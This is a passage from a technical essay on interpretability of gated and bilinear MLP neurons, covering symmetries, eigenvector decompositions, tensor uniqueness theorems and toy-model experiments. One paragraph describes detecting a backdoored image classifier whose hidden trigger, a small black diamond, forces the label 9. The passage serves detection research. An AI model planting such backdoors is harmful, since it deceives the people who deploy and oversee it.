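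Gating makes the dip matter more. At a gate pre-activation of −1.278, a SwiGLU neuron outputs −0.278v, or −5.6 if v is 20. The dip also reverses the sign of the neuron's effect. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe a hypothetical neuron whose gate detects that a verb is likely to come next, and whose value and output weights both represent the word "review". When a verb is likely, the neuron strengthens any existing evidence for or against "review". When a verb is slightly unlikely, the gate is weakly negative and the neuron weakens that evidence.

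### Two readings in one neuron

Each of a gated neuron's two readings can be positive or negative, which gives four combinations of signs:

| Gate | Value | Output of a SwiGLU neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Positive, can be large |
| Positive | Negative | Negative, can be large |
| Negative | Positive | Negative, at most 0.278 times the value |
| Negative | Negative | Positive, at most 0.278 times the value |

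A positive output can thus come from two different combinations of gate and value signs, and so can a negative one. No combination is necessarily the most common. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in the language model OLMo-7B whose gate was positive and value negative 67.7% of the time.

The sign of a gated neuron's output is arbitrary. Gerstner and Schütze note that flipping the signs of both the value weights and the output weights changes nothing, because the two changes cancel. Multiplying the value weights by any nonzero number and dividing the output weights by the same number also changes nothing. Two copies of a model could therefore compute the same function while a given neuron is positive in one copy wherever it is negative in the other. The weights of an ungated SiLU neuron can't be flipped or rescaled this way. In SwiGLU, the gate's sign is still fixed, since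 SiLU treats positive and negative numbers differently. In a bilinear unit, the signs of any two of the three weight vectors can be flipped together without changing the function.

None of these sign changes moves a feature off its neuron's axis. The value branch gives a more serious argument for loosening. Suppose that several neurons have the same gate weights. Each neuron's output is then the same number f(g) times its own value reading. The network could rotate the value readings among these neurons in any way, and the output weights could undo the rotation exactly. Nothing would then favor lining up features in the value branch with particular neurons in the group. If the gates were similar rather than identical, the output weights could not undo the rotation exactly, but the error might be small. ReLU neurons lack this freedom, because neurons with the same input weights are copies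 of each other.

How far this applies depends on how many neurons in trained models have similar gates. Gerstner and Schütze compare weight vectors only within each neuron, so their results do not show how many there are. They report that a neuron's gate and value weights are often nearly at right angles yet seem to represent the same concept, an arrangement they call double checking. A second reading direction therefore need not make a neuron's meaning more mixed, and a conjunction of two related signals may be more specific than either alone.

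*Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) offers some evidence that features are spread across gated neurons. It measured how concentrated responses were on particular Fourier frequencies, the features of interest, in small transformers trained on toy tasks. Single neurons scored 0.17 on average, while the direction along which the hidden layer varied most scored 0.48 with a SiLU gate and 0.49 with a GELU gate. The paper calls this a "rotated representation", meaning that the clean features lie along combinations of neurons. The loosening view predicts this pattern, but a comparison of two smooth gates does not show that gating caused it.

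### Why multiplication still singles out neurons

Those who think gated layers keep features strongly tied to neurons reply that the multiplication is elementwise: each neuron's gate multiplies only that neuron's value. So rotating the value branch alone changes what the layer computes, even though that branch has no activation function.

Two neurons are enough to see why. Their outputs are f(g₁)v₁ and f(g₂)v₂. Rotating the values by 45° changes the outputs to

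f(g₁)(v₁ − v₂)/√2 and f(g₂)(v₁ + v₂)/√2.

To recover f(g₁)v₁, the output weights would have to remove the term f(g₁)v₂ from the first expression. The second expression contains only multiples of f(g₂), so it cannot cancel that term unless the two gates stay in a fixed proportion, which is the shared-gate exception again. If the gates vary independently, no output matrix can recover the original output. Rotating only the gate readings also fails, because each gate would then multiply the wrong combination of values.

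The mismatch from rotation also doesn't shrink when the readings are small. If two SwiGLU neurons have gate and value readings that are both (c, −c), rotating the values before the multiplication and rotating the products after it give outputs that differ by 141% of the original output's length at c = 0.1, 128% at c = 1 and 100% at c = 10. In an ungated SiLU layer, small pre-activations leave an almost linear map that the network can rotate with little error. In a SwiGLU layer, small gate readings leave gv/2, a bilinear unit scaled by a half, which still pairs each gate with its value.

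Because SiLU(g) − SiLU(−g) = g, adding a bias-free SwiGLU layer's responses to x and −x cancels the even part of every gate and leaves each neuron with the product gv. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) uses a similar split in a method for recovering a gated layer's weights from its responses alone. The method follows the same stages for SwiGLU and GeGLU but uses different formulas. If gated layers could be rotated freely, responses alone could not reveal which weights belonged to which neuron.

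The reply refutes the claim that gating removes the special status of the neuron axes. Gating changes what a neuron's activation means, since the value now depends on two projections of the input and its sign is a convention, but the neuron remains a distinct unit of the computation. As with ungated layers, this shows that the layer has a privileged basis, but not that trained features align with it. The argument from smooth functions is stronger, because GELU and SiLU layers can approach a regime where rotations have little effect, and some trained layers are close to linear.

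In a bilinear layer, applying the same rotation to two neurons' gate readings (g₁, g₂) and value readings (v₁, v₂) preserves the sum g₁v₁ + g₂v₂, because rotating two vectors together leaves their dot product unchanged. If the two neurons have the same output weights, only this sum reaches the residual stream, so the original and rotated pairs compute the same function. A SiLU or GELU gate removes this symmetry, because the rotation changes the contribution from the gate function's even part.

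## The case for giving up neurons in bilinear layers

A bilinear layer can often compute the same output with quite different sets of neurons, so its neurons may be the wrong parts to study. Pearce and colleagues propose analysing the quadratic function that the layer computes and splitting it into eigenvectors, which do not depend on which set of neurons computes the function. The case is strong for one output at a time but weaker for a whole layer, because many outputs share the same neurons and may together determine them.

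### From neurons to a tensor

A bilinear neuron multiplies two linear functions of its input x, w·x and v·x, and adds the result times its output weights p to the residual stream. The product (w·x)(v·x) equals xᵀ(wvᵀ)x, where the entry w_i v_j in row i and column j of the matrix wvᵀ is the weight of x_i x_j.

Part of this matrix has no effect on the neuron's output. A neuron with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) computes x₁x₂, and its matrix has a 1 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere. Swapping w and v moves the 1 to the bottom left, but the neuron still computes x₁x₂. Both matrices have the same symmetric part, ½(wvᵀ + vwᵀ), and only that part affects the output.

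Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, showed that the matrices of all the neurons fit into a third-order tensor, an array of numbers with three indices. With the output weights included, the entry for output k and inputs i and j is a sum over the neurons a:

T_kij = Σ_a p_ak w_ai v_aj.

This form is attractive because it shows how a layer builds new features out of old ones. A ReLU layer multiplies each pre-activation by 1 or 0, and in general we can only find out which by running the layer. In a bilinear layer the multiplier is w·x, a linear function of the input, so if the input is a sum of features, the neuron's output expands into one term for each pair of features. Sharkey used this expansion to write out a whole one-layer transformer. The MLP's input is the token's embedding plus attention's output, so the MLP's output splits into products within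 each of these parts and products between them.

Sharkey also remarks that linear maps imply no privileged basis, so the choice of directions for describing the two linear readings of the input is somewhat arbitrary. This is true of each input matrix alone, but the elementwise product of the two readings privileges the neuron axes. The case against neurons therefore has to rest on what reaches the output.

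Pearce and colleagues fix an output direction u, such as the direction that raises the score of one digit in an image classifier. The layer's output along u is

u·MLP(x) = xᵀQx, where Q = Σ_a (u·p_a) ½(w_a v_aᵀ + v_a w_aᵀ).

Because Q is symmetric, it has real eigenvalues λ_i and perpendicular unit eigenvectors e_i, and the same output equals

u·MLP(x) = Σ_i λ_i (e_i·x)².

Each term squares the input's projection onto a single eigenvector, so the sum has no cross terms. The sum over all eigenvectors is exact. Keeping only the terms with the largest-magnitude eigenvalues gives the closest approximation to Q with that number of terms.

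### One output does not determine its neurons

Take two neurons that square x₁ and x₂, and add their outputs to get x₁² + x₂². A second pair squares (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2 instead. It computes the same function, because

x₁² + x₂² = ((x₁ + x₂)² + (x₁ − x₂)²)/2.

At x = (3, 1), the original pair gives 9 + 1 = 10 and the rotated pair gives 8 + 2 = 10, so we cannot tell from the output which pair produced it.

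If we replace the squares with absolute values, the two pairs no longer agree. At the same point, |x₁| + |x₂| is 4, while the rotated version gives (4 + 2)/√2 = 4.24. The absolute value is twice the even part of ReLU, and it creates a crease wherever a neuron's reading is zero. The creases of |x₁| + |x₂| lie along the two axes, so they show which directions the neurons read. The function x₁² + x₂² has no creases, and its level curves are circles, so it is the same in every direction.

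Neurons that multiply two different readings have the same freedom. For example,

x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ = ((x₁ + x₃)(x₂ + x₄) + (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ − x₄))/2.

When two or more bilinear neurons contribute to a single output, a continuous range of other sets of neurons would produce the same output. A neuron is uniquely determined only when it contributes alone, because a product of two linear functions of the input factors in just one way, apart from the order and scale of the factors.

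Arefin, Heidari and colleagues (2026), in *CP-MLPs*, proved how few neurons one output needs. A neuron with two different readings is a difference of two squares:

(w·x)(v·x) = ((w + v)·x)²/4 − ((w − v)·x)²/4.

One neuron can therefore supply one positive and one negative eigenvalue of Q, so the smallest sufficient number of neurons is the number of positive eigenvalues or the number of negative ones, whichever is larger. The function x₁² + x₂² needs two neurons, but x₁² − x₂² needs only one, which multiplies x₁ + x₂ by x₁ − x₂. Arefin and colleagues confirmed the rule by training small layers on quadratic functions of eight inputs. The error stayed high with one neuron fewer than predicted and dropped to the limit of numerical precision at the predicted number.

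By this rule, a layer with 512 inputs needs at most 512 neurons to compute any single output. One of the language models that Pearce and colleagues study has MLPs with 512 inputs and 2,048 neurons, four times that maximum.

Eigenvectors remove the ambiguity only if the eigenvalues differ. In x₁² + x₂², both eigenvalues are 1, so any perpendicular pair of directions is a valid choice of eigenvectors, including the two diagonals. When two eigenvalues are close but not equal, the eigenvectors are unique, but a small change in the weights can rotate them by a large angle.

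### Several outputs together can

Suppose the layer above has to produce two outputs, y₁ = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ and y₂ = x₁x₂ − x₃x₄, with only two neurons. Neither output is a multiple of the other, so each neuron must be a linear combination of the outputs and therefore have the form αx₁x₂ + βx₃x₄. This is a product of two linear functions of the input only if α or β is zero, so one neuron has to compute a multiple of x₁x₂ and the other a multiple of x₃x₄. The first output alone allowed a continuous family of neuron pairs, and adding the second determines the pair up to order and scale.

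For a larger layer, the question becomes whether the tensor splits into neurons in only one way. The best-known condition is Kruskal's theorem, stated in *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions* (2026). It concerns a tensor that is a sum of R terms, each built from three vectors a, b and c. The Kruskal rank of a list of vectors is the largest k for which every k of them are linearly independent. If the three lists have Kruskal ranks k_a, k_b and k_c, the terms are unique up to order and scale when

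2R ≤ k_a + k_b + k_c − 2.

This works for neurons that square one reading, because each contributes a single term built from p, w and w. With d inputs, d outputs and typical weights (all except a set of measure zero), the condition allows up to (3d − 2)/2 neurons. Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025) derive the same limit in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*.

Kruskal's theorem never applies to the symmetric tensor when each neuron has two different input weight vectors, w and v. Each neuron then contributes two terms, one for w and v and one for v and w, with the same output weights p. Because the two copies of p are linearly dependent, the Kruskal rank of the output weights is 1. R neurons give 2R terms, so even if the other two Kruskal ranks had their maximum value of 2R, the theorem would require 4R ≤ 2R + 2R + 1 − 2, which is false for every R. The theorem can apply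 to the tensor before symmetrisation, but the layer's function does not determine that tensor.

The remedy is to treat each neuron's symmetric matrix as one block of rank 2. In *On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor*, Domanov and De Lathauwer (2018) prove that the decomposition of an I × J × K tensor into R blocks of rank L is unique for typical blocks if R ≤ min((J − L)(K − L), I). With d inputs, d outputs and L = 2, this allows up to d neurons once d is at least 4. A bilinear layer's blocks are symmetric, while theirs need not be, but the reasoning in the two-output example extends to the symmetric case. When there are no more neurons than outputs, each neuron is a combination of the outputs, and for typical weights no other combination is a single product.

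| Neurons | Outputs | Largest number guaranteed unique for typical weights | With d = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring or bilinear | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squaring | d | (3d − 2)/2 | 767 |
| Bilinear | d | d | 512 |

Realistic layers are wider than this. According to *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026), an MLP typically has two to four times as many neurons as the residual stream has coordinates. With 512 coordinates, that means 1,024 to 2,048 neurons, so none of these guarantees applies.

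The neurons of such layers may still be unique because, as Tarasov and colleagues stress, Kruskal's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Usevich and colleagues note that uniqueness is impossible with more than d(d + 1)/2 squaring neurons, where d is the input width, because their squares must then be linearly dependent. This limit is 131,328 at a width of 512, and the products that bilinear neurons compute are also linearly dependent above it. Much looser guarantees exist for squaring neurons when the layer has at least as many outputs as neurons, but a transformer's MLP has fewer outputs than neurons because it writes to the narrower residual stream.

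Counting weights gives a lower ceiling on the number of neurons that can be unique, but it also gives some reason to expect uniqueness at realistic widths. For 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the symmetric tensor contains about 67 million independent numbers, and each bilinear neuron has 1,534 adjustable weights once scale is set aside. Beyond about 43,800 neurons, there are more weights than numbers to match, so the neurons cannot be unique. A layer with 2,048 neurons has only about 3.1 million weights, far fewer than the numbers they must match. With a single output, about 2.1 million weights would have to match only 131,328 numbers, so many different choices of weights would give the same output. A low count does not prove uniqueness, and training may produce weights that are far from typical. For example, if several neurons have nearly the same output weights, rotating their readings has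 little effect on any output.

The argument from one output therefore does not carry over to a whole layer. For any single output, the division into neurons is arbitrary, but the same neurons must produce hundreds of outputs, and only one division may be able to do that. Even if the layer's function determines a unique set of neurons, they need not be interpretable, because neuron alignment depends on which features training places on each neuron.

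### What eigenvectors show in trained models

Pearce and colleagues first tested their method on a small classifier with one bilinear layer that recognizes handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. For each digit, they set u to the direction that raises its score. Few of the eigenvalues were large. Displayed as images, the leading eigenvectors looked like strokes or whole digits. For the digit 5, two of them responded to the top stroke in different positions, and the next two responded to the bottom curve. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors for each digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%.

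The leading eigenvectors were also similar across training runs, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9 depending on model size. This is expected if different runs learn nearly the same quadratic function for a given digit, because their eigenvectors would then closely match wherever the eigenvalues are well separated, even if their neurons were entirely different. The result supports using eigenvectors to compare models, but it does not show that the neurons were less consistent or harder to interpret.

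Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear model on a task from a public interpretability challenge, for which the right answer was known in advance. The classifier had to label images "true" if they resembled either a particular 1 or its photographic negative. The trained model had one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector reproduced the target image. Squaring suits this task unusually well, because the square of a reading is the same for an image pattern and its negative.

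The clarity of the eigenvectors also depended on training. Without regularisation, they picked out stray pixels near the edges of the images. Adding random noise to the training images made the eigenvectors look more like digits. Pearce and colleagues treat this as an advantage, since they could see the overfitting from the weights alone.

Language models lack such an obvious set of output directions, so Pearce and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the inputs and outputs of the MLPs and used the output features as u. Their best example, which they say they cherry-picked, comes from a six-layer model trained on simple children's stories. One output feature, which they call the "not good" feature, raises the probability of positive words such as "good" when the context suggests a negative word such as "bad" and the current word is "not".

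The output feature's matrix Q has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel. Adding a negation feature increases the input's projection onto the eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue, and the output rises. These two eigenvectors predict the output feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66 overall, and 0.76 on inputs where that feature is active.

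The two terms also combine into a single product. With A and B for the readings along the two eigenvectors,

0.62A² − 0.66B² = (0.79A + 0.81B)(0.79A − 0.81B).

The readings on the right are about 92 degrees apart. Because the sentiment and negation features interact strongly with each other but hardly at all with themselves, one factor mostly reads sentiment and the other negation. These factors are easier to understand than the eigenvectors, each of which mixes the two features. Their product also has exactly the form of a bilinear neuron, so a single neuron could compute what the eigenvectors describe. We can't tell from Q whether any single neuron in the trained model comes close, because Q is a sum over all the neurons.

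Pearce and colleagues then examined many output features in this model and in two larger ones trained on web text, with 162 million and 335 million parameters. When a feature was active, its leading eigenvector alone predicted its activation with an average correlation of around 0.65. With two eigenvectors, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for most features. A correlation of 0.75 means that about 56% of the variance is explained, so two eigenvectors usually capture the main part of a feature's computation but still miss a good deal.

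These figures also depend on the autoencoder. In the largest model, Pearce and colleagues trained one autoencoder design for five lengths of time, each twice the last. With longer training, the mean correlation with two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. Two dictionaries with similar reconstruction error, the usual measure of quality, can therefore make the layer look much more or less simple.

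### What eigenvectors cannot settle

One of the method's main attractions is that it works from weights alone. This is less true in a deep model when u comes from a sparse autoencoder, which learns its directions from data, although the eigenvectors still follow from the weights once u is known. Pearce and colleagues also describe an alternative that needs no features, which flattens the tensor's two input indices into one and uses a singular value decomposition to find the output directions with the largest weights. On MNIST, the leading direction roughly separated digits with a strong vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a strong horizontal one, chiefly 5. Less important directions were harder to describe.

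Eigenvectors must also be perpendicular, even when the concepts' directions are not. Suppose an output is (a·x)² + (b·x)², where a and b are unit vectors 60 degrees apart that each detect one concept. The eigenvectors lie along a + b and a − b, with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5, so each depends on both concepts, whereas two neurons reading a and b would keep them separate. Such cases should be common in superposition, where features overlap. Pearce and colleagues expect the restriction to matter most when many eigenvalues are large, and suggest sparse dictionary methods for decomposing the tensor without requiring perpendicular directions.

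We therefore have to check whether an eigenvector has a single clear meaning, as we do for a neuron. Pearce and colleagues say that nothing guarantees it. Squaring adds another ambiguity, because inputs along e and −e have the same effect on the output but may represent different things.

There are also many more eigenvectors than neurons, because each output direction has its own set. In the children's-story model, there are up to 512 eigenvectors for each of an autoencoder's 2,048 output features, or about a million in total. Keeping two per feature reduces this to 4,096, still twice the number of neurons in the layer. Neurons have the advantage that all outputs share them, so an analyst who understands a neuron can reuse that understanding for every feature it helps build.

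### Tensor methods without eigenvectors

Some comparisons between models need neither neurons nor eigenvectors. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) measures the similarity of two models by the angle between their symmetrised tensors. The score is 1 exactly when one model's function is a positive multiple of the other's, so it does not depend on whether a mechanism is in one neuron or spread over many.

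Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested the measure on a classifier of house numbers with a backdoor, a hidden rule that made it read 96% of images with a small black diamond as a 9. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed high. To see how clearly each measure distinguished models before the attack from models after it, they subtracted the average similarity between the two groups from the average similarity within them. The gap was 0.09 for outputs on clean images, 0.15 for a direct comparison of weights and 0.24 for the tensors. It rose to 0.43 for the part of the tensor that controls the score for 9. Outputs on images with the diamond gave a larger gap, 0.62, but computing it requires knowing what triggers the backdoor.

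The method extends to attention if a product of two linear attention patterns replaces the softmax. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer of this kind on varied text and tracked its tensor across 101 checkpoints, finding stages of training that were less distinct in other measures. The full tensor of a deep model would be too large to build because each layer multiplies the polynomial's degree, so their algorithm compares models one layer at a time instead. They say the main limitation is that the method only works for polynomial models, which excludes most state-of-the-art systems.

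### How far the argument reaches into SwiGLU models

One way around that restriction is to change the model. SiLU is z·sigmoid(βz) with β = 1, and at β = 0 this function becomes the linear function z/2. Pearce and colleagues took TinyLlama, a SwiGLU model with 1.1 billion parameters, and lowered β from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens of further training. After another 280 million tokens, the loss was about 0.05 higher than in a copy trained on the same data with β kept at 1. The conversion used very little data compared with the 3 trillion tokens of the original training, but it produced a new model, and an eigenvector found there need not describe a computation in the original. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) instead proposes a gate function designed to match SwiGLU's performance while keeping the weight structure of bilinear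 layers.

Another way is to approximate an existing model without changing it. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derive formulas for the polynomial that best fits an MLP or gated layer when its inputs follow a normal distribution. For a small ReLU network trained on MNIST, a quadratic explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs, measured on synthetic inputs with the same class averages and covariances as the digits. Belrose and Rigg leave transformers to future work. Whipp's results for language models are less encouraging, since small quadratic corrections usually improved a linear fit very little. Higher degrees are hardly practical, because each added degree multiplies the number of coefficients by the input width.

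The terms that a quadratic leaves out are the ones that help to identify neurons. For small gate readings g, a SwiGLU neuron outputs

SiLU(g)·v = gv/2 + g²v/4 − g⁴v/48 + …

The first term is a bilinear neuron, with all the freedom described above. Arefin and colleagues analyse the other terms degree by degree and point out that the same neurons have to produce every term. A new set of neurons that preserved the quadratic term would usually change the cubic one. The condition given by Usevich and colleagues depends heavily on the degree. With a single output, it guarantees nothing for two or more neurons that square their readings, but it covers up to (3d − 2)/2 neurons that cube them.

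In the sum-of-squares example, the bilinear layer gave 10 at x = (3, 1) with either pair of neurons. A SwiGLU layer in which each neuron uses its reading as both gate and value gives 9.30 with the original pair and 9.16 with the rotated one. A single output is enough to tell the pairs apart, although the values differ by only 1.5%.

A ReLU gate makes the neurons easier to locate. *Divine Benevolence is an x²* (2026) describes gated layers as piecewise quadratic functions. A ReGLU layer is exactly bilinear within each region where the same gates are open, and the regions meet where some neuron's gate reading is zero. At (3, 1), every gate in both pairs is open, and both pairs output 10. At (3, −1), the rotated pair still outputs 10, but the original pair outputs 9 because one of its gates has closed.

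## Does the activation function pull features onto neurons? Experiments in small networks

An elementwise nonlinearity distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions, but training need not align features with them. Small networks trained on artificial data can be used to test whether it does, because the experimenter chooses the features and can check how the network represents each one. In these networks, an activation function on the hidden layer does encourage features to align with neurons, provided that the task needs the nonlinearity and there are enough neurons for the features. It is less clear which activation function has the strongest effect.

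### A ReLU on the hidden layer

The pentagon of five features described earlier came from a model with no activation function on its hidden layer. With x for the list of feature strengths, that model computes

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

and training adjusts W and b to make x′ reproduce x. Because the hidden layer is linear, rotating it need not change the output, so the individual entries of W mean little. Elhage and colleagues then added a ReLU to the hidden layer:

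h = ReLU(Wx),  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

In this version, each entry of W measures how strongly one neuron responds to one feature. Many neurons in the trained models respond to only one feature.

The version they studied most closely had ten features and five neurons, with each feature three quarters as important as the one before. At each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 models and examined the one with the lowest loss. When features were present at least half the time, every neuron was monosemantic. When features were present between about 20% and 50% of the time, the three most important each kept their own neuron and the next three shared the remaining two. One of those three activated both neurons, and the other two activated one each. When features were present 4% of the time or less, each feature corresponded to a different one of the ten possible pairs of neurons.

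These features involved only one or two neurons each, whereas a feature pointing in a random direction would have involved all five. The neuron axes therefore still mattered after the neurons became polysemantic. As the features became rarer, the representation went from aligned to partially aligned.

Elhage and colleagues point out a weakness in this model. Copying the input requires no thresholds, so the hidden ReLU only makes the task harder. When they allowed biases on the hidden layer, training made them all positive, which kept the neurons above zero, where a ReLU is linear. Without biases, many features could supply a similar positive offset. Training can therefore remove the pull towards the axes if the task doesn't benefit from the nonlinearity.

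Their next model did need the ReLU, because its target was the absolute value of each feature. Two neurons can compute this, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and a network with three features and six neurons learned that arrangement. With 100 features and 40 neurons, all neurons were monosemantic when features were present at least 30% of the time. A few were slightly polysemantic at 10%, and all were highly polysemantic at 0.1%. In between, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Such a neuron looks more monosemantic than it is if we examine only its strongest activations.

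Computing the absolute value favours alignment unusually strongly, because a neuron that mixed two features would put its crease in the wrong place. The result shows that neurons align with features when the required computation treats each feature separately, but not all computations do.

### Rotating the preferred axes

Another way to test the activation function's influence is to change which directions it favours. Bird did this in the Spotlight Resonance experiments by applying tanh along a chosen set of perpendicular unit vectors b_i:

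σ(x) = Σ_i tanh(x·b_i) b_i.

If the b_i are the neuron axes, this is ordinary elementwise tanh. If they point elsewhere, the function favours those directions instead of the neuron axes. Bird trained autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it, on the small images of MNIST and CIFAR. The rest of the set-up avoided favouring the neuron axes. Training used plain gradient descent with momentum, since optimisers such as Adam scale each weight's update separately. The main experiments also had no activation function before the measured layer, so the limits of tanh could not shape the activations directly.

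To measure alignment, Bird takes two preferred directions and rotates a unit vector, the "spotlight", through a full circle in the plane they span. At each angle, the method calculates the share of activation vectors that lie within a fixed angle of the spotlight, 26° in the main result. Activations that gather around perpendicular preferred directions produce a peak every 90°. Peaks halfway between the preferred directions indicate anti-alignment, and a flat curve indicates no relation.

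In an autoencoder with 24 neurons in the measured layer, the curve was low and nearly flat before training, and afterwards its average peaked at the preferred directions. In some planes the spotlight caught around 90% of the images at its peak, but in many others it caught almost none. In a smaller network, Bird repeated the sweep with the neuron axes and with random directions, and neither gave a regular oscillation.

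Most of this result follows from symmetry, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that representations follow the function rather than the neurons. If R rotates the b_i onto the neuron axes, the function is R⁻¹tanh(Rx), and absorbing R and R⁻¹ into the neighbouring weights leaves an ordinary tanh network. Gradient descent from rotation-symmetric starting weights trains both networks in the same way, so the rotated network must behave like the ordinary one expressed in a different basis. The informative findings are that alignment occurred at all and that nothing else in the set-up was strong enough to favour the neuron axes.

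These experiments lacked a comparison with a function that prefers no direction. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, supplied one, called isotropic tanh:

f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) x/‖x‖.

Isotropic tanh shortens a vector without changing its direction, so it commutes with every rotation. It matches elementwise tanh along each axis and differs elsewhere. For example, both send (1, 0) to (0.76, 0), but elementwise tanh sends (1, 1) to (0.76, 0.76), while isotropic tanh sends it to (0.63, 0.63).

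Activations tended to form narrow clusters arranged symmetrically around the axes with the elementwise function, but mostly formed a smooth continuum with the isotropic one, although the plots varied. Bird found the same contrast in a family of functions based on leaky ReLU. Since only the activation function changed, this is the most direct evidence that an elementwise function causes activations to organise around its axes. In Bird's preliminary results, clustering was also associated with higher reconstruction error, so it may not help the network.

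Both methods look at activation vectors, which are not the same as feature directions. Suppose two features each have their own neuron and are equally strong on some image. The activation vector then lies 45° from both axes, outside a 26° spotlight, even though both features are perfectly aligned. The spotlight can miss aligned features that often occur together. A cluster near an axis shows that one direction dominates for certain inputs, but it doesn't show what those inputs have in common.

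Bird looked into that for a few hand-picked directions. One in the CIFAR network seemed to separate woodland scenes from sky and water, and another separated vehicles from pets. Others showed no such pattern, and Bird treats these findings as preliminary.

Activations do not always move towards the preferred directions either. Bird also tried sets of n + 1 evenly spaced directions in an n-dimensional layer. Activations lay between these directions in the smaller autoencoders and close to them in the larger ones. One possible reason is capacity. A layer with n neurons has 2n positive and negative half-axes but 2ⁿ corners between them, so the corners can hold many more distinct codes, though with more interference. An activation function can therefore organise a representation around the axes without putting one feature on each.

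### Comparisons that change only the output function

Bird's experiments do not cover GELU or SiLU. Lad and Kostolansky (2023), in *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models*, compared both with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and SoLU, a function that multiplies each pre-activation by its softmax weight within the layer. Their results seem at first to show which functions give cleaner neurons. However, their models compute

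h = Wx,  x′ = f(Wᵀh + b),

so the function f acts only on the output. The hidden layer is linear and we can rotate it freely. The comparison is therefore about superposition, and it has no bearing on whether features align with hidden neurons.

Lad and Kostolansky describe hidden coordinates as monosemantic or polysemantic, but when a model has several hidden dimensions, a rotation can change those labels without changing the model's output. Their smallest experiment doesn't have this problem because it compresses two features into one dimension, where no such rotation is possible. Once each feature was absent more than 90% of the time, the ReLU models nearly always stored both, while many GELU and SiLU models still stored only one.

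A likely reason is that ReLU removes negative interference completely. Two features can point in opposite directions along one dimension, and when one is present, the other's output is zero. GELU turns an input of −1 into −0.16, so some error remains unless the bias makes the input more negative. Tanh gives −0.76 for the same input, and the tanh models showed almost no superposition, much like linear ones.

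Lad and Kostolansky found the most superposition with sigmoid and SoLU, reporting nearly 20 features per dimension in models that compressed 200 features into 20 dimensions. That can't be a literal count, since 200 features in 20 dimensions average at most 10 per dimension. Elhage and colleagues' version of this measure sums squared weights, so the large weights a sigmoid needs to produce outputs near 0 or 1 would inflate the result.

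Lad and Kostolansky suggest that GELU and SiLU may be more interpretable than other functions in larger models. Their experiment doesn't support this, because a transformer's MLP, unlike their toy model, applies its activation function to the hidden neurons and not to the output. A later, informal rerun of the toy model with 26 functions besides ReLU casts doubt even on the ranking for superposition. Small changes in a function's shape greatly changed the amount of superposition but had little effect on the loss, and the write-up describes GELU both as reducing superposition and as one of the functions with the most superposition.

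### Neurons that specialise in clusters

In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) compared networks with ReLU, GELU, ReGLU and SwiGLU units in the hidden layer, trained on data whose features they had chosen.

Each input has 60 coordinates and belongs to one of 25 clusters. The first 25 coordinates identify the cluster. For cluster 7, coordinate 7 is close to 1 and the other 24 are close to 0, with noise of standard deviation 0.125. The target depends on only one of the next 25 coordinates, and the cluster determines which one. For cluster 7, the target is a fixed function of coordinate 32, such as a sine or a cubic, and for cluster 8 it is a function of coordinate 33. The other 24 vary just as widely but don't affect the target. The last ten coordinates are noise.

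The network has one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons. It is not given the cluster labels, so to do well it has to infer each input's cluster and then use the right coordinate.

The first measure, specialisation, concerns a neuron's input weights w. Let μ_c be the direction that identifies cluster c and v_c the direction that predicts its target, both of length 1. The score for cluster c is

S_c = √((w·μ_c)² + (w·v_c)²) / ‖w‖,

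which is the cosine of the angle between w and the plane containing the two directions. A neuron counts as specialised if its best score over all clusters is at least 0.9, so that at least 81% of its squared weight lies in one cluster's plane. A gated neuron has to pass with both its gate and its value weights, for the same cluster.

The second measure, monosemanticity, is a specialised neuron's mean squared activation on its own cluster divided by the sum of its mean squared activations on all 25 clusters. A neuron that fired equally on all of them would score 0.04. In the table, a monosemantic neuron is one that scores above 0.5.

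Abedsoltan and colleagues apply these measures only to active neurons. To select these, they rank neurons by the size of their input weights times the size of their output weight, and keep the smallest set that accounts for 99.9% of the total. The figures are averages over three training runs. The last column is the product of the two shares, which gives the percentage of active neurons that are both specialised and monosemantic.

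| Unit | Active neurons | Specialised (% of active) | Monosemantic (% of specialised) | Both (% of active) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16 | 66 | 10 |
| GELU | 431 | 78 | 46 | 36 |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44 | 96 | 42 |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 58 | 72 | 41 |

Chance does not explain the specialised neurons. When Abedsoltan and colleagues randomised the weight directions within the cluster-identifying coordinates and within the predictive ones, keeping the amount of weight in each group fixed, none of the randomised neurons reached 0.9.

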